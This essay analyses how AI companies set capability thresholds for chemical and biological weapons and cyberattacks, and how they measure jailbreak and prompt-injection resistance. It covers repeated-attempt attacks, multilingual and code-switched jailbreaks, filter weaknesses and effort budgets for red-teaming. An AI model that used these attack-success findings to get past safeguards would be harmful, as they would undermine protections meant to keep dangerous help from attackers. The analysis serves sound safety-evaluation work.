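Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards because its tests had not ruled out that the model could substantially increase the ability of people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3, the third of the numbered safety levels Anthropic was then using, was meant for models that could give that much help. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in an interview excerpted by Longterm Wiki that the model had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models in internal tests.

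A company in this position needs two cutoff scores, one below which it can rule out the danger and one above which it can confirm it. Suppose these are 30% and 60%, and a model scores 45%. The model gets ordinary safeguards if the company requires proof of danger before it acts, and stronger ones if it requires proof of safety.

The burden of proof also affects how test results combine. If a company can rule out a danger only when every important test looks safe, one worrying result is enough to require stronger safeguards. If it has to confirm the danger on every test, one reassuring result is enough to avoid them. A company could therefore make its rule more lenient by changing the burden of proof, even if every test's cut-off stayed the same.

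Anthropic has since moved away from such pairs of marks. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes Anthropic's February 2026 policy as placing less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. Anthropic still errs on the side of caution for known weapons when the evidence is unclear, but it has been less strict about new types of weapon. When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it decided the model didn't cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

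Under the approach Anthropic took with Opus 4, that much doubt might have counted as crossing the threshold. Anthropic did add safeguards, so the practical difference was smaller than the difference in verdicts. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a LessWrong essay, argues that such cases show a need for official levels between the thresholds. It proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warnings for when a model starts to remove the bottlenecks that hold attackers back.

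### The biology verdicts of late 2026

Anthropic's findings for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 build on its assessment of Mythos 5.1, which had the following results on evidence relevant to CB-2:

| Evidence | Published mark | Mythos 5.1's result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Mean above the 75th percentile of 57 people | Exceeded |
| The same test, higher mark | Mean above the best person | One of eight attempts at prediction beat the best person |
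| Predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Better than a published protein model | Exceeded |
| Biology experts' ratings of uplift | None | Median of 2 out of 4 |
| Attempt by Anthropic's science fellows to plan an attack | None | Plans only marginally feasible |
| Biologists' plans to protect a crop from an engineered disease | None | Generalists did almost as well as specialists |

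The model exceeded a published mark on both automated tests, so a rule that required only one such result would have put it over CB-2. Anthropic decided that it was not over CB-2 because of the evidence from people, for which it had published no marks. It considers the automated tests necessary but not sufficient.

The company listed four weaknesses that it regarded as disqualifying. The model lacked new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and sometimes misrepresented the findings of papers it cited. Its laboratory plans also presented guesses as confident estimates and ignored limits on space and staff. The CB-2 threshold depends on whether the model can replace a world-leading specialist. If such a specialist needs all four abilities, a serious weakness in one is enough to keep the model below the threshold, even if its other results are good.

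Whether the argument works depends on what the rest of the attacker's team can do. CB-2 assumes a well-funded team, whose members may be able to correct some of these mistakes. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. In the crop exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This gives some reason for concern, because it is evidence that people with general training can make up for part of what the model lacks. However, five teams are too few to settle the matter, and specialists still noticed technical problems that the model had missed.

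#### Opus 5.5

Anthropic reached the same verdict on Opus 5.5 in September, treating it as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. In its summary of findings, Anthropic said the model differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and that several of the disqualifying weaknesses hadn't improved. The summary gives no new cut-off. If a specialist needs all four abilities, one remaining weakness would be enough to keep the model below CB-2, so the verdict is consistent with the earlier reasoning.

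Comparing each model with the last is efficient but risky, because a series of modest gains can add up to a large one. The standard has also changed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new chemical and biological weapons among its recent policy changes. A fixed description of how good a model's ideas, judgement and plans must be to reach the threshold would make it easier to see how far the model is from it.

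#### Mythos 5.2

In November, Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. Mowshowitz quotes extracts from the model's system card that describe another exercise, with one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

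The time saved rose by almost 80%, while feasibility remained low. If an attack requires a feasible plan, the low feasibility score should count for more than the time saved, which supports Anthropic's verdict. But Anthropic did not say what feasibility score would change its verdict, so the score of 3 could be far below that threshold or close to it.

Mowshowitz doubted that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in danger, and there is reason to share his doubt when a task has several necessary steps. If a model has success rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three steps that are all necessary, and the last rate improves to 0.9, its average rises from 0.63 to 0.90, but its chance of completing the task rises ninefold, from 0.081 to 0.729. A company that clears models because of one or two remaining weaknesses should expect the danger to rise quickly once those are gone, and needs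 safeguards ready before then.

### Expert judgement or fixed rules?

Experts can notice that a test has stopped working. A fixed rule that included the DNA test would keep counting its scores even though Anthropic no longer trusts them. Experts can also find problems that a test with known answers would miss, such as quantities wrong by a factor of ten or a plan that depends on a wrong assumption. For Mythos 5.1, a simple rule based on any one alarm would probably have given the wrong answer about CB-2.

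*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment published on LessWrong, agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2 but objected that the verdict depended too much on the subjective views of perhaps fewer than ten experts. Only three of them rated the model's help with chemical weapons. With so few people, choosing a different expert could change the result. The review also warned that such slow methods may become impractical as models improve faster, and noted that Anthropic seemed to have introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

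Fixed rules are easier for outsiders to check, but a precise cut-off is only as reliable as the test it is based on. According to the same review, the RNA test may have underestimated Mythos 5.1, because the human participants had an estimated two to ten times the model's resources. The model had already exceeded the lower mark, but more computing power might have raised its average above the best person's score.

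A company can use expert judgement and still commit itself to a rule. Anthropic, for example, could announce in advance how many expert ratings of 4, the top uplift rating, and what level of feasibility would together count as crossing CB-2. None of its experts has yet given any model a 4. Experts would still rate the models, but the company couldn't wait to see the ratings before deciding what they meant. If the experts later found that a test was faulty, Anthropic could depart from the rule and publish its reason.

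Outsiders would also need to see the evidence. Anthropic gave third parties a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, such as those from autonomous behaviour. The review found no sign that Anthropic had done so for chemical and biological weapons, where the verdict relied most on opinion. The review proposed giving an independent assessor all the unpublished data and the chance to ask questions, as SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had when it examined one of Anthropic's recent Risk Reports. The assessor could then publish a conclusion without revealing dangerous details.

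## Should the average attempt count, or the best one?

The score on a single test is often a summary too, because testers run each task several times. They can report the share of attempts that succeed, or count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, Irregular gives both figures for ten long cyberattack scenarios. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 27% and solved six. Sol would therefore be below a 50% cut-off if it applied to the average, but above it if it applied to the share of scenarios solved at least once, which was 60%.

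### How much do more attempts help?

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 2%, 50 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give 87%.

The formula can badly overstate the danger if tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose 2% of tasks always succeed and the rest never do. The average is again 2%, but further attempts don't make any more tasks succeed. The table shows the share of tasks that succeed at least once in these two cases and in one between them.

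| How the model's successes are spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance on every task | 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 20% chance on one task in ten, none on the rest | 2% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Certain success on 2% of tasks, none on the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

For a given average, the formula gives the highest possible figure. The actual figure is lower if success rates vary between tasks, and testers can measure that variation only by repeating the same tasks.

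An attacker's chance of success also depends on whether they need one particular answer. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to model how the chance of success varies between requests. It treats attackers who make a new harmful request each time separately from those who repeat one request. If the distribution has parameters 0.2 and 9.8, the average chance of success per attempt is 2%. After 50 attempts, attackers who change their request each time have a 64% chance of at least one success, while those who repeat a single request have a 31% chance on average.

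### What repeated sampling found

Testing each request only once can miss harmful answers, even when no jailbreak is used. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests in plain wording to Llama 2-7B, a small, older open model. None produced a harmful answer on a single attempt. When they sent each request 100 times, an AI grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

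These two results are compatible. If every request had the same chance of success, that chance would have to be about 0.7% per attempt to reach 50% within 100 attempts. At that rate, all 50 requests would fail on the first attempt about 71% of the time.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, April 2026) compared shallow and deep testing on four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The study used about 225 prompts, five from each risk category in the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. The shallow test collected three answers per prompt at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's answers least random. On average, 14.4% of answers failed. Three models failed roughly 7% to 11% of the time, and the fourth failed about 32% of the time. All three answers were safe in 82% of prompt-model pairs.

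For the deep test, Broadwater collected 100 answers to each prompt at temperature zero, 50 at temperature 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. The failure rates of models with similar benchmark scores now differed by up to a factor of two, and some models changed rank. Many prompts that had looked safe occasionally produced failures. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 answers.

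Three answers to a prompt are too few to detect occasional failures. A model that answers a prompt unsafely 5% of the time will give three safe answers in a row 86% of the time, but 100 in a row only 0.6% of the time.

Broadwater's conclusion that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk is only partly right. Sampling more answers makes a given prompt more likely to fail at least once, but it doesn't raise the expected share of answers that fail. The differences between the two tests may also come from the higher temperatures or from the benchmark's scoring, which gives half marks for refusals and partial answers. Some failures were incoherent answers, which are of little use to an attacker. The study is good evidence that three answers can't establish that a prompt is safe, but weaker evidence of how much benchmark scores understate the models' danger.

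### Time, tools and refusals

Extra attempts are only one way to get more out of a model. When OpenAI's experts tested whether Astra could break into a hardened browser, they gave it web access, a very high reasoning setting and up to 64 helper agents. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some of the released browser's protections, then needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. If the experts had stopped after a day, they would have recorded a failure. The experts were only allowed to supervise, so a skilled attacker who contributed ideas might have succeeded sooner.

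How refusals are scored can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in writing. Astra scored 63.3% when refusals counted as wrong and 90% when they counted as right, against a cut-off of 80%. With refusals counted as right, Astra exceeded the cut-offs on three of the four tests for the High level in biology instead of two.

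OpenAI describes the adjusted score as a conservative upper bound, because the model might have got some of the refused questions wrong. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Its method would give about 86% on the same 60 questions, so both adjustments put Astra over the cut-off.

Testing a "helpful-only" version, which is trained not to refuse, avoids some of this guesswork, but it doesn't always score higher. Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version 0.35 on a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein. On a test of predicting which animal cells certain viruses can enter, they scored 0.42 and 0.45 respectively. OpenAI ran both versions and used the higher result, which is sensible when the aim is to find the most a model can do. All four scores were well below the cut-offs of 0.60 and 0.75, so the verdict would have been the same with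 either version.

### When the scoring method decides the result

Even a model's best score can understate its ability if the test fails to record its answers correctly. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, September 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and 48,662 questions. On one benchmark, the open model Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when software extracted its choice from a written answer, but 86.6% when the testers compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. Another open model, Qwen3.6, scored higher with written answers (85.9%) than with probabilities (59.2%).

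Gemma-4 would lead by 0.7 points if a company used each model's higher score, but Qwen3.6 would lead by 6.4 points if it averaged the two. For a capability threshold, the higher score is usually the better guide, because a person could still read a correct answer that the test missed because of a formatting problem.

Some of the errors were larger. One benchmark limited answers to five tokens (words or pieces of words), but the service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, but the model still scored 0.3% because the scoring software found matching letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. On another benchmark, changing only the prompt's style moved scores by up to 40 points.

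The highest score can also be wrong. On one task, Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions, and both were correct. It scored 100% because the benchmark's scoring method excluded unreadable answers. Counting them as wrong would have given it 0.2%. With the procedure Berriche and colleagues used to standardise the tests, it scored 70.9%. A rule that takes the best result should therefore apply only to results that someone has checked for such errors.

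Berriche and colleagues' standard procedure moved nine of the ten models by at least three places in at least one benchmark's ranking. The audit shows that a low score is weak evidence of safety until someone has read the model's answers. It doesn't show that any frontier company's cyber verdict is wrong, because the benchmarks mostly test security knowledge and analysis rather than the ability to carry out attacks.

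### The average attack and the best attack

A safeguard's average attack success rate includes all the attacks that failed. If 499 of 500 attacks fail and the last one works on every harmful request, the average success rate is about 0.2%. But anyone who finds or buys the successful attack can get everything the safeguard was meant to block.

OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the additional filters that protect the released product, using both average and best-attempt measures. One test used a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, cybersecurity and violence, and OpenAI reported the share that Astra refused, which is an average. In the other test, attackers held conversations with Astra and adapted to its replies. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts, and OpenAI reported how the pass rate changed with n. Astra did better than earlier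 models on both tests.

The two measures can look very different for prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks on average. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, allowed up to 15 attempts in each scenario and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one would succeed against Astra, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so part of the gap between Astra's results may have nothing to do with the number of attempts. But even a 0.21% failure rate matters for a widely used agent, because over 1,000 independent attacks it would give an 88% chance of at least one success.

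#### People against automated attackers

The best attack found so far may be much weaker than the best one available. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports a comparison from October 2026 between an automated red-teaming system and the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find ways past its safeguards. Anthropic had set a goal of developing a method that would outperform hundreds of bounty participants combined.

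The comparison paired each of eight bounty questions with each of three generations of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, for a total of 24 pairs. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

A company that judged its classifiers by the best bounty submission would therefore have overestimated their strength against a more capable attacker. The average success rate of all submissions would have been even more misleading, because weak submissions lower it without making the classifiers safer.

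Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the outcome itself, and it hasn't published success rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the winning attacks got complete answers or only slightly better ones. It also hasn't said how many attempts were made or how much computing power was used. An automated system can make many attempts in parallel, so two days of its work may involve more effort than months of human work. The result may owe as much to that extra effort as to better methods.

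### Can attackers keep the best result?

The main argument for counting the best attempt is that attackers can discard their failures, just as they can choose the weakest slice. But they can only do this if they can tell which attempts succeeded. With software this is often easy, because attackers can see whether they have gained control of the computer. A novice with ten plans for making a pathogen may have no idea which would work. If only one would, and the novice picks at random, the chance of success is 10%, the same as the average success rate across the ten plans.

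Experts gain more from repeated attempts because they can reject bad answers, so the best attempt is a better guide than the average for Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns expert-backed teams. The average may be a reasonable measure for CB-1, the threshold for people with basic training, on tasks where those people can't check the answers.

Attackers may also be banned before they succeed. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a 10% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens has a 2 / (2 + 10), or 17%, chance of succeeding. With five accounts, the chance rises to 60%. A safeguard that bans people quickly can therefore be effective even if it doesn't block every request, as long as new accounts are hard to get.

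One success may also not be enough for an attacker. OpenAI is less concerned about a single biological answer getting past one layer of its defences, because it expects attackers to need repeated, tailored help with several steps. An attacker who needs five answers and has an independent 64% chance of getting each has only an 11% chance of getting all five. A universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests, removes that independence. The attacker needs to find it only once, so the best result is the right one to count for such attacks.

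### Setting an effort budget

As testers make more attempts, their best result can only stay the same or rise. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning, the technique behind all current language models. If a threshold required that no attack ever succeed, every model would probably fail given enough effort. In practice, a company could pass by ending its search for attacks early, and the company that searched most diligently would get the worst result.

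A threshold on the best attempt therefore has to state an effort budget, which sets how hard the testers must try. The number of attempts isn't enough, because an expert with good tools can do more in ten attempts than a novice in a hundred. The budget should also cover:

- working time and computing power
- the model's tools and reasoning setting
- the testers' skill and what they can see of the system

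Computing power alone is a poor measure of effort. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used about 200,000 GPU-hours to run Astra, not counting the attacking models. OpenAI says better attack software now lets it test more effectively with the same computing power. A company that met a fixed GPU-hour budget with outdated software would run a weaker test. OpenAI's testers could also read Astra's private reasoning and the internal rules for its safeguards, so they may have found weaknesses with less effort than an outsider would need.

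Comparisons between models or attacks need equal budgets too. On one older model, Nguyen and colleagues found that one jailbreak method led another by 32 percentage points. The first method trailed by 50 points after they changed how it searched and how many answers each method could produce. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that aren't comparable.

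More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, it will mark at least one answer as harmful in 63% of sets of 100 safe answers. In Nguyen and colleagues' test with 100 attempts per request, a grader that only looked for refusal phrases counted every request as a success, while the AI grader counted half. People should check the answers marked harmful before a company decides that a safeguard has failed.

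The number of test attempts should depend on the threat model. People using an ordinary account may have only a few attempts before the company notices them, while a state-backed team could keep trying for months. Models with downloadable weights need more test attempts because attackers can run them privately without risking a ban. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such models with single messages and longer conversations, and found weaknesses in every model.

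A company could then require, for example, that no more than 5% of harmful tasks succeed within 100 attempts by testers of a stated skill. It should set the limit on attempts before testing and publish the results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, so that readers can see whether the success rate is still rising. It could also require that finding a working attack take at least a certain number of hours, which is close to what Clymer and colleagues measure with their red team. If the testers never succeed, the result is only a lower bound on the time needed, but extra testing doesn't count against the company unless it uncovers a faster attack.

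Budgets need regular revision because attempts get cheaper. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, so an attacker spending the same amount could expect about three times as many successes.

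## Should each language have its own threshold?

An attacker whose request fails in English can translate it and try again. None of the company frameworks described above has a rule for this. Whether they need one depends on how much safeguards differ between languages, and why.

### Is English the safest language?

Early research suggested that models were less safe in some languages than in others. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in English and nine other languages. When multilingual prompts were combined with malicious instructions, ChatGPT gave unsafe output 80.9% of the time and GPT-4 40.7%. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) compared models' responses to the same malicious prompts in several languages and found that unsafe answers were much more common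 in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training.

Newer results are less uniform. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test that Singapore's AI Safety Institute led with government bodies from seven other countries and the European Union. The partners translated over 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. People then judged whether the answers were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

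On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Most languages scored slightly below English, but all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. The gaps were larger in some harm categories. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaks. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

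Both models scored above 60% overall in every language, so they would have passed a 60% floor for each language despite the weak results on jailbreaks. Floors therefore need to apply to each combination of language and harm, at least for the most serious harms.

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested models in 12 languages with 45,000 items, some taken from material by native speakers and the rest translated or adapted from English. On its vulnerability score, where lower is safer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 5.9 in Thai, 14.0 in English and 28.3 in Hungarian. GPT-4o was safest in English, at 15.6, and weakest in Hungarian, at 30.5. Both models are now old, and the scores aren't strictly comparable across languages because the items differ. Still, *LinguaSafe* classes both Thai and Hungarian as medium-resource languages, so the gap between Claude's scores in the two suggests that the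 amount of available text is a poor guide to where a model will be weak.

More recent models also vary widely. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has 450 jailbreak prompts for each of ten countries, written in a main language of that country and about local matters. One Korean prompt concerns fraud involving *jeonse*, a system of large housing deposits. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against five of the models.

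| Model | Average of ten countries | United States | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 9.1 (UAE) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 21.1 (UAE) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.1 | 7.1 | 40.4 (UAE) |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6 | 3.1 | 48.2 (Spain) |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1 | 40.4 | 63.8 (UAE) |

Grok 4.20 looks slightly safer than Claude Opus 4.6 on the American prompts alone, but its average over all ten countries is five times as high. Under a 10% limit, Opus 4.6 would pass on average but fail in the UAE, while Sonnet 4.5 would pass in every country. Each country has its own prompts, so the effect of Arabic can't be separated from the effect of the subjects chosen for the UAE. The results also concern harms such as fraud, self-harm and misinformation rather than weapons of mass destruction.

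### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

A low refusal rate in Swahili could be due to the model, the language or a few unusual prompts. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Here the models are the students, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is:

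P(safe) = σ(αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols have these meanings:

- θⱼ is the model's general level of safety, and δⱼL is how much that level changes in language L.
- βᵢ is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- γL is the extra difficulty of language L across all prompts, and τᵢL is the extra difficulty of this one prompt in that language.
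- αᵢ is how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose α = 1, θ = 2 and β = 0, so the model responds safely 88% of the time in English. If δ = −0.5, γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.7 in Swahili, the total falls from 2 to 0.5 and the probability of a safe response falls to 62%. A developer could address the change in δ by training the model on more Swahili. But the largest part of the gap comes from τ, so the developer should first check whether the prompt was badly translated.

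Zhang and colleagues applied this to 61 configurations of models from five families, where a configuration is a model with particular settings for randomness. They ran MultiJail's 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, which produced 1.9 million responses.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, including all 16 from Grok and all four from DeepSeek. Grok's failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Many configurations are the same model with different settings, so the count overstates how broad the pattern is. However, on a second benchmark, 22 of 53 configurations also did worst in English, including eight more GPT configurations.

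Grok's failure rate was 6 to 9 points higher in English than in any low-resource language, even after Zhang and colleagues corrected for the possibility that it seemed safer in other languages because it misunderstood the requests. They found signs of misunderstanding in only 2.2% of cases, and they don't know why the gap remains.

Their finding is the opposite of Choi and colleagues' result for Grok 4.20, which did best on the American prompts. The two studies used different versions of Grok and different prompts, so both results may be right. A company can't assume that its next model will be weakest in the same languages as its last one.

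The results for τ matter most for setting floors. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts had a prompt-specific extra difficulty larger than the language's general effect, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The prompts with the largest τ values were more often about theft, property crime and weapons than about abstract subjects such as discrimination. This is another reason to set floors for combinations of language and harm.

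Responses in low-resource languages also varied more from one attempt to the next, so testing each prompt once is less reliable in those languages, and an attacker may gain more by repeating a prompt.

### Jailbreaks that lose their force in translation

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) found in *ROK-FORTRESS* that translating an attack can make it weaker. Their benchmark, from Scale AI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, has 1,235 harmful tasks. It is more relevant to company frameworks than most multilingual tests because 389 of the tasks concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

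Lee and colleagues measured how much harmful content an answer contained, as well as whether the model refused. Each task has a list of up to seven harmful items an answer might include, each weighted from 1 to 3 by severity. A refusal scores 0. If a task has three items, weighted 3, 2 and 1, an answer that includes only the item weighted 2 scores 2/6, or 33 out of 100.

On tasks that didn't refer to a particular country, 12 of 14 models had lower harm scores in Korean than in English. The average difference across these tasks was about 10 points. Moving a task from an American to a Korean setting, with local institutions and places, lowered the score by another 4 points on average.

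Lower compliance in Korean may not mean that Korean speakers are better protected. The prompts were jailbreaks that experts had refined against American models, and some of the wording that made them effective may have been specific to English. Lee and colleagues therefore removed the jailbreaks, leaving only a plain request of one or two sentences. The five closed models, whose weights aren't public, still complied less often in Korean, by an average of 4.5 points, but the five open models from outside Korea now complied 6 points more often in Korean.

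For the open models, the translated jailbreaks were misleading about which language was weaker. A company that translates its best English attacks may therefore meet a floor in other languages too easily. Native speakers need to develop attacks in their own language, with as much time and skill as the English testers have.

### Can the graders read the answers?

Most large tests use an AI model to grade the answers, and its accuracy can also vary by language. In the joint test, the automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, the figure was 5% or less. In the most common type of disagreement, the tested model gave harmful information after a warning, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

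Errors of this size can reverse a verdict. Suppose the floor is 90% and the grader accepts 95% of answers in both English and Japanese, so the model passes in both. If the grader disagrees with people on 5% of the English answers, people would accept at least 90% of them, and the model would still pass. If it disagrees on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, people would accept between 76% and 86% of them, and the model would fail.

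Better graders reduce the problem. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the grader, and it agreed with two human evaluators on 93% to 97% of 300 responses in ten languages. But native speakers judged the responses in only three of the non-English languages, and the evaluators relied on Google Translate for the rest.

Bad translations are another source of error. In MultiJail, a request to hot-wire a car had become a request to warm one, and a request about drugging a drink had become one about stealing it. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but serious mistakes were unusually common among the prompts with the most extreme τ values. When Ning and colleagues had a language model translate prompts without further checks, they found errors in 71% of a Bengali sample and 36% of a Malay one. Rounds of estimating and correcting the errors reduced these figures to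 12% and 3%.

Even a correct translation can change what a test measures. In the joint test, one Cantonese prompt was about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian evaluators found that the prompt no longer described an offence because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada, and a model that helped would have done nothing wrong.

### Three causes of a gap

Even with good prompts and graders, a company needs to know why more harmful requests succeed in one language than in another. The model may refuse less often, or the separate filters may miss more requests. The model's ability in the language also matters, because an answer that gets through may be useless.

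#### Weaker refusals

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked inside small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) for weaker refusals in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili.

While a model processes a prompt, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Oppong and colleagues averaged these states over harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe English prompts. The result, r_en, is a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. They calculated the same difference, r_L, in each African language and measured how much of the English direction it retained:

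retained share = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

The share would be 100% if the two differences were identical, 0 if they were unrelated, and negative if they pointed in opposite directions. It was below 10% for nearly every combination of model and language, and often negative. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at about 27%.

These percentages measure how much of the direction a model retains, and a model that retains 5% doesn't necessarily refuse 5% as often. The evidence is also correlational. Incomprehension may explain some failures, since the models often produced garbled text, especially in Amharic, but it can't explain all of them, because Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili. Much larger models may behave differently.

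#### Weaker filters

Filters miss requests in languages they handle badly, and may also miss requests that mix languages or use a different script. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that it is unclear whether worse safety outside English comes from the models, the filters or both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. If the model refuses equally well in two languages but the product lets more requests through in one of them, the filter is probably the cause.

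Weaknesses may depend on how a prompt uses languages rather than on which language it uses. *Minionese*, a 2026 benchmark covering 18 languages, compares ordinary translation with three other methods, including code-switching, which mixes languages in one prompt, and transliteration, which writes a language in another script. Each method produced a different pattern of weaknesses. A filter could therefore pass tests in both Hindi and English but fail on a mixture of the two.

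#### Weaker ability

A model that doesn't refuse but gives useless help is less dangerous than its refusal rate suggests. In this invented example, 1,000 harmful requests arrive in each of four languages:

| Language | Model refuses | Filter blocks, of the rest | Useful, of the answers that get through | Useful harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 90% | 80% | 8 |
| Weaker refusals | 60% | 90% | 80% | 32 |
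| Weaker filter | 90% | 40% | 80% | 48 |
| Weaker refusals and ability | 60% | 90% | 10% | 4 |

The second and fourth languages have the same refusal rate, but attackers get eight times as many useful answers in the second. The third has the same refusal rate as English but is the most dangerous of the four. Under a threshold based only on refusal rate, English and the third language would count as equally safe, and the second and fourth would fail.

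Weak ability can also make a model look well safeguarded. Choi and colleagues tested 27 models built for particular countries and recorded how often each gave an irrelevant or incoherent reply. Models with lower attack success tended to give more such replies. The correlation was −0.81, though part of it is automatic because such a reply can't also count as a successful attack. Of seven local models with attack success below 35%, four failed to engage with the request more often than they properly refused it.

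This kind of safety may not last. If the next version of a model becomes fluent in the fourth language but its refusal rate stays the same, the number of useful harmful answers will rise from 4 to 32. Attackers may not have to wait for a new version, because they could make the request in the weak language and ask for the answer in English.

People who speak the language may also gain more from a mediocre answer than English speakers would, because they have fewer other sources. In the earlier example, the model raised novices' success rate from 10% to 25%. If it raised the rate from 2% to 20% among speakers of another language, a smaller share would succeed, but the uplift would be larger, at 18 percentage points instead of 15. For this reason, the Forum wants testers to measure what people could achieve with web searches and reference works in their own language.

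### What the Forum proposes

The Forum's proposals, published in July 2026, cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum says evaluations of these risks are especially concentrated in English. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

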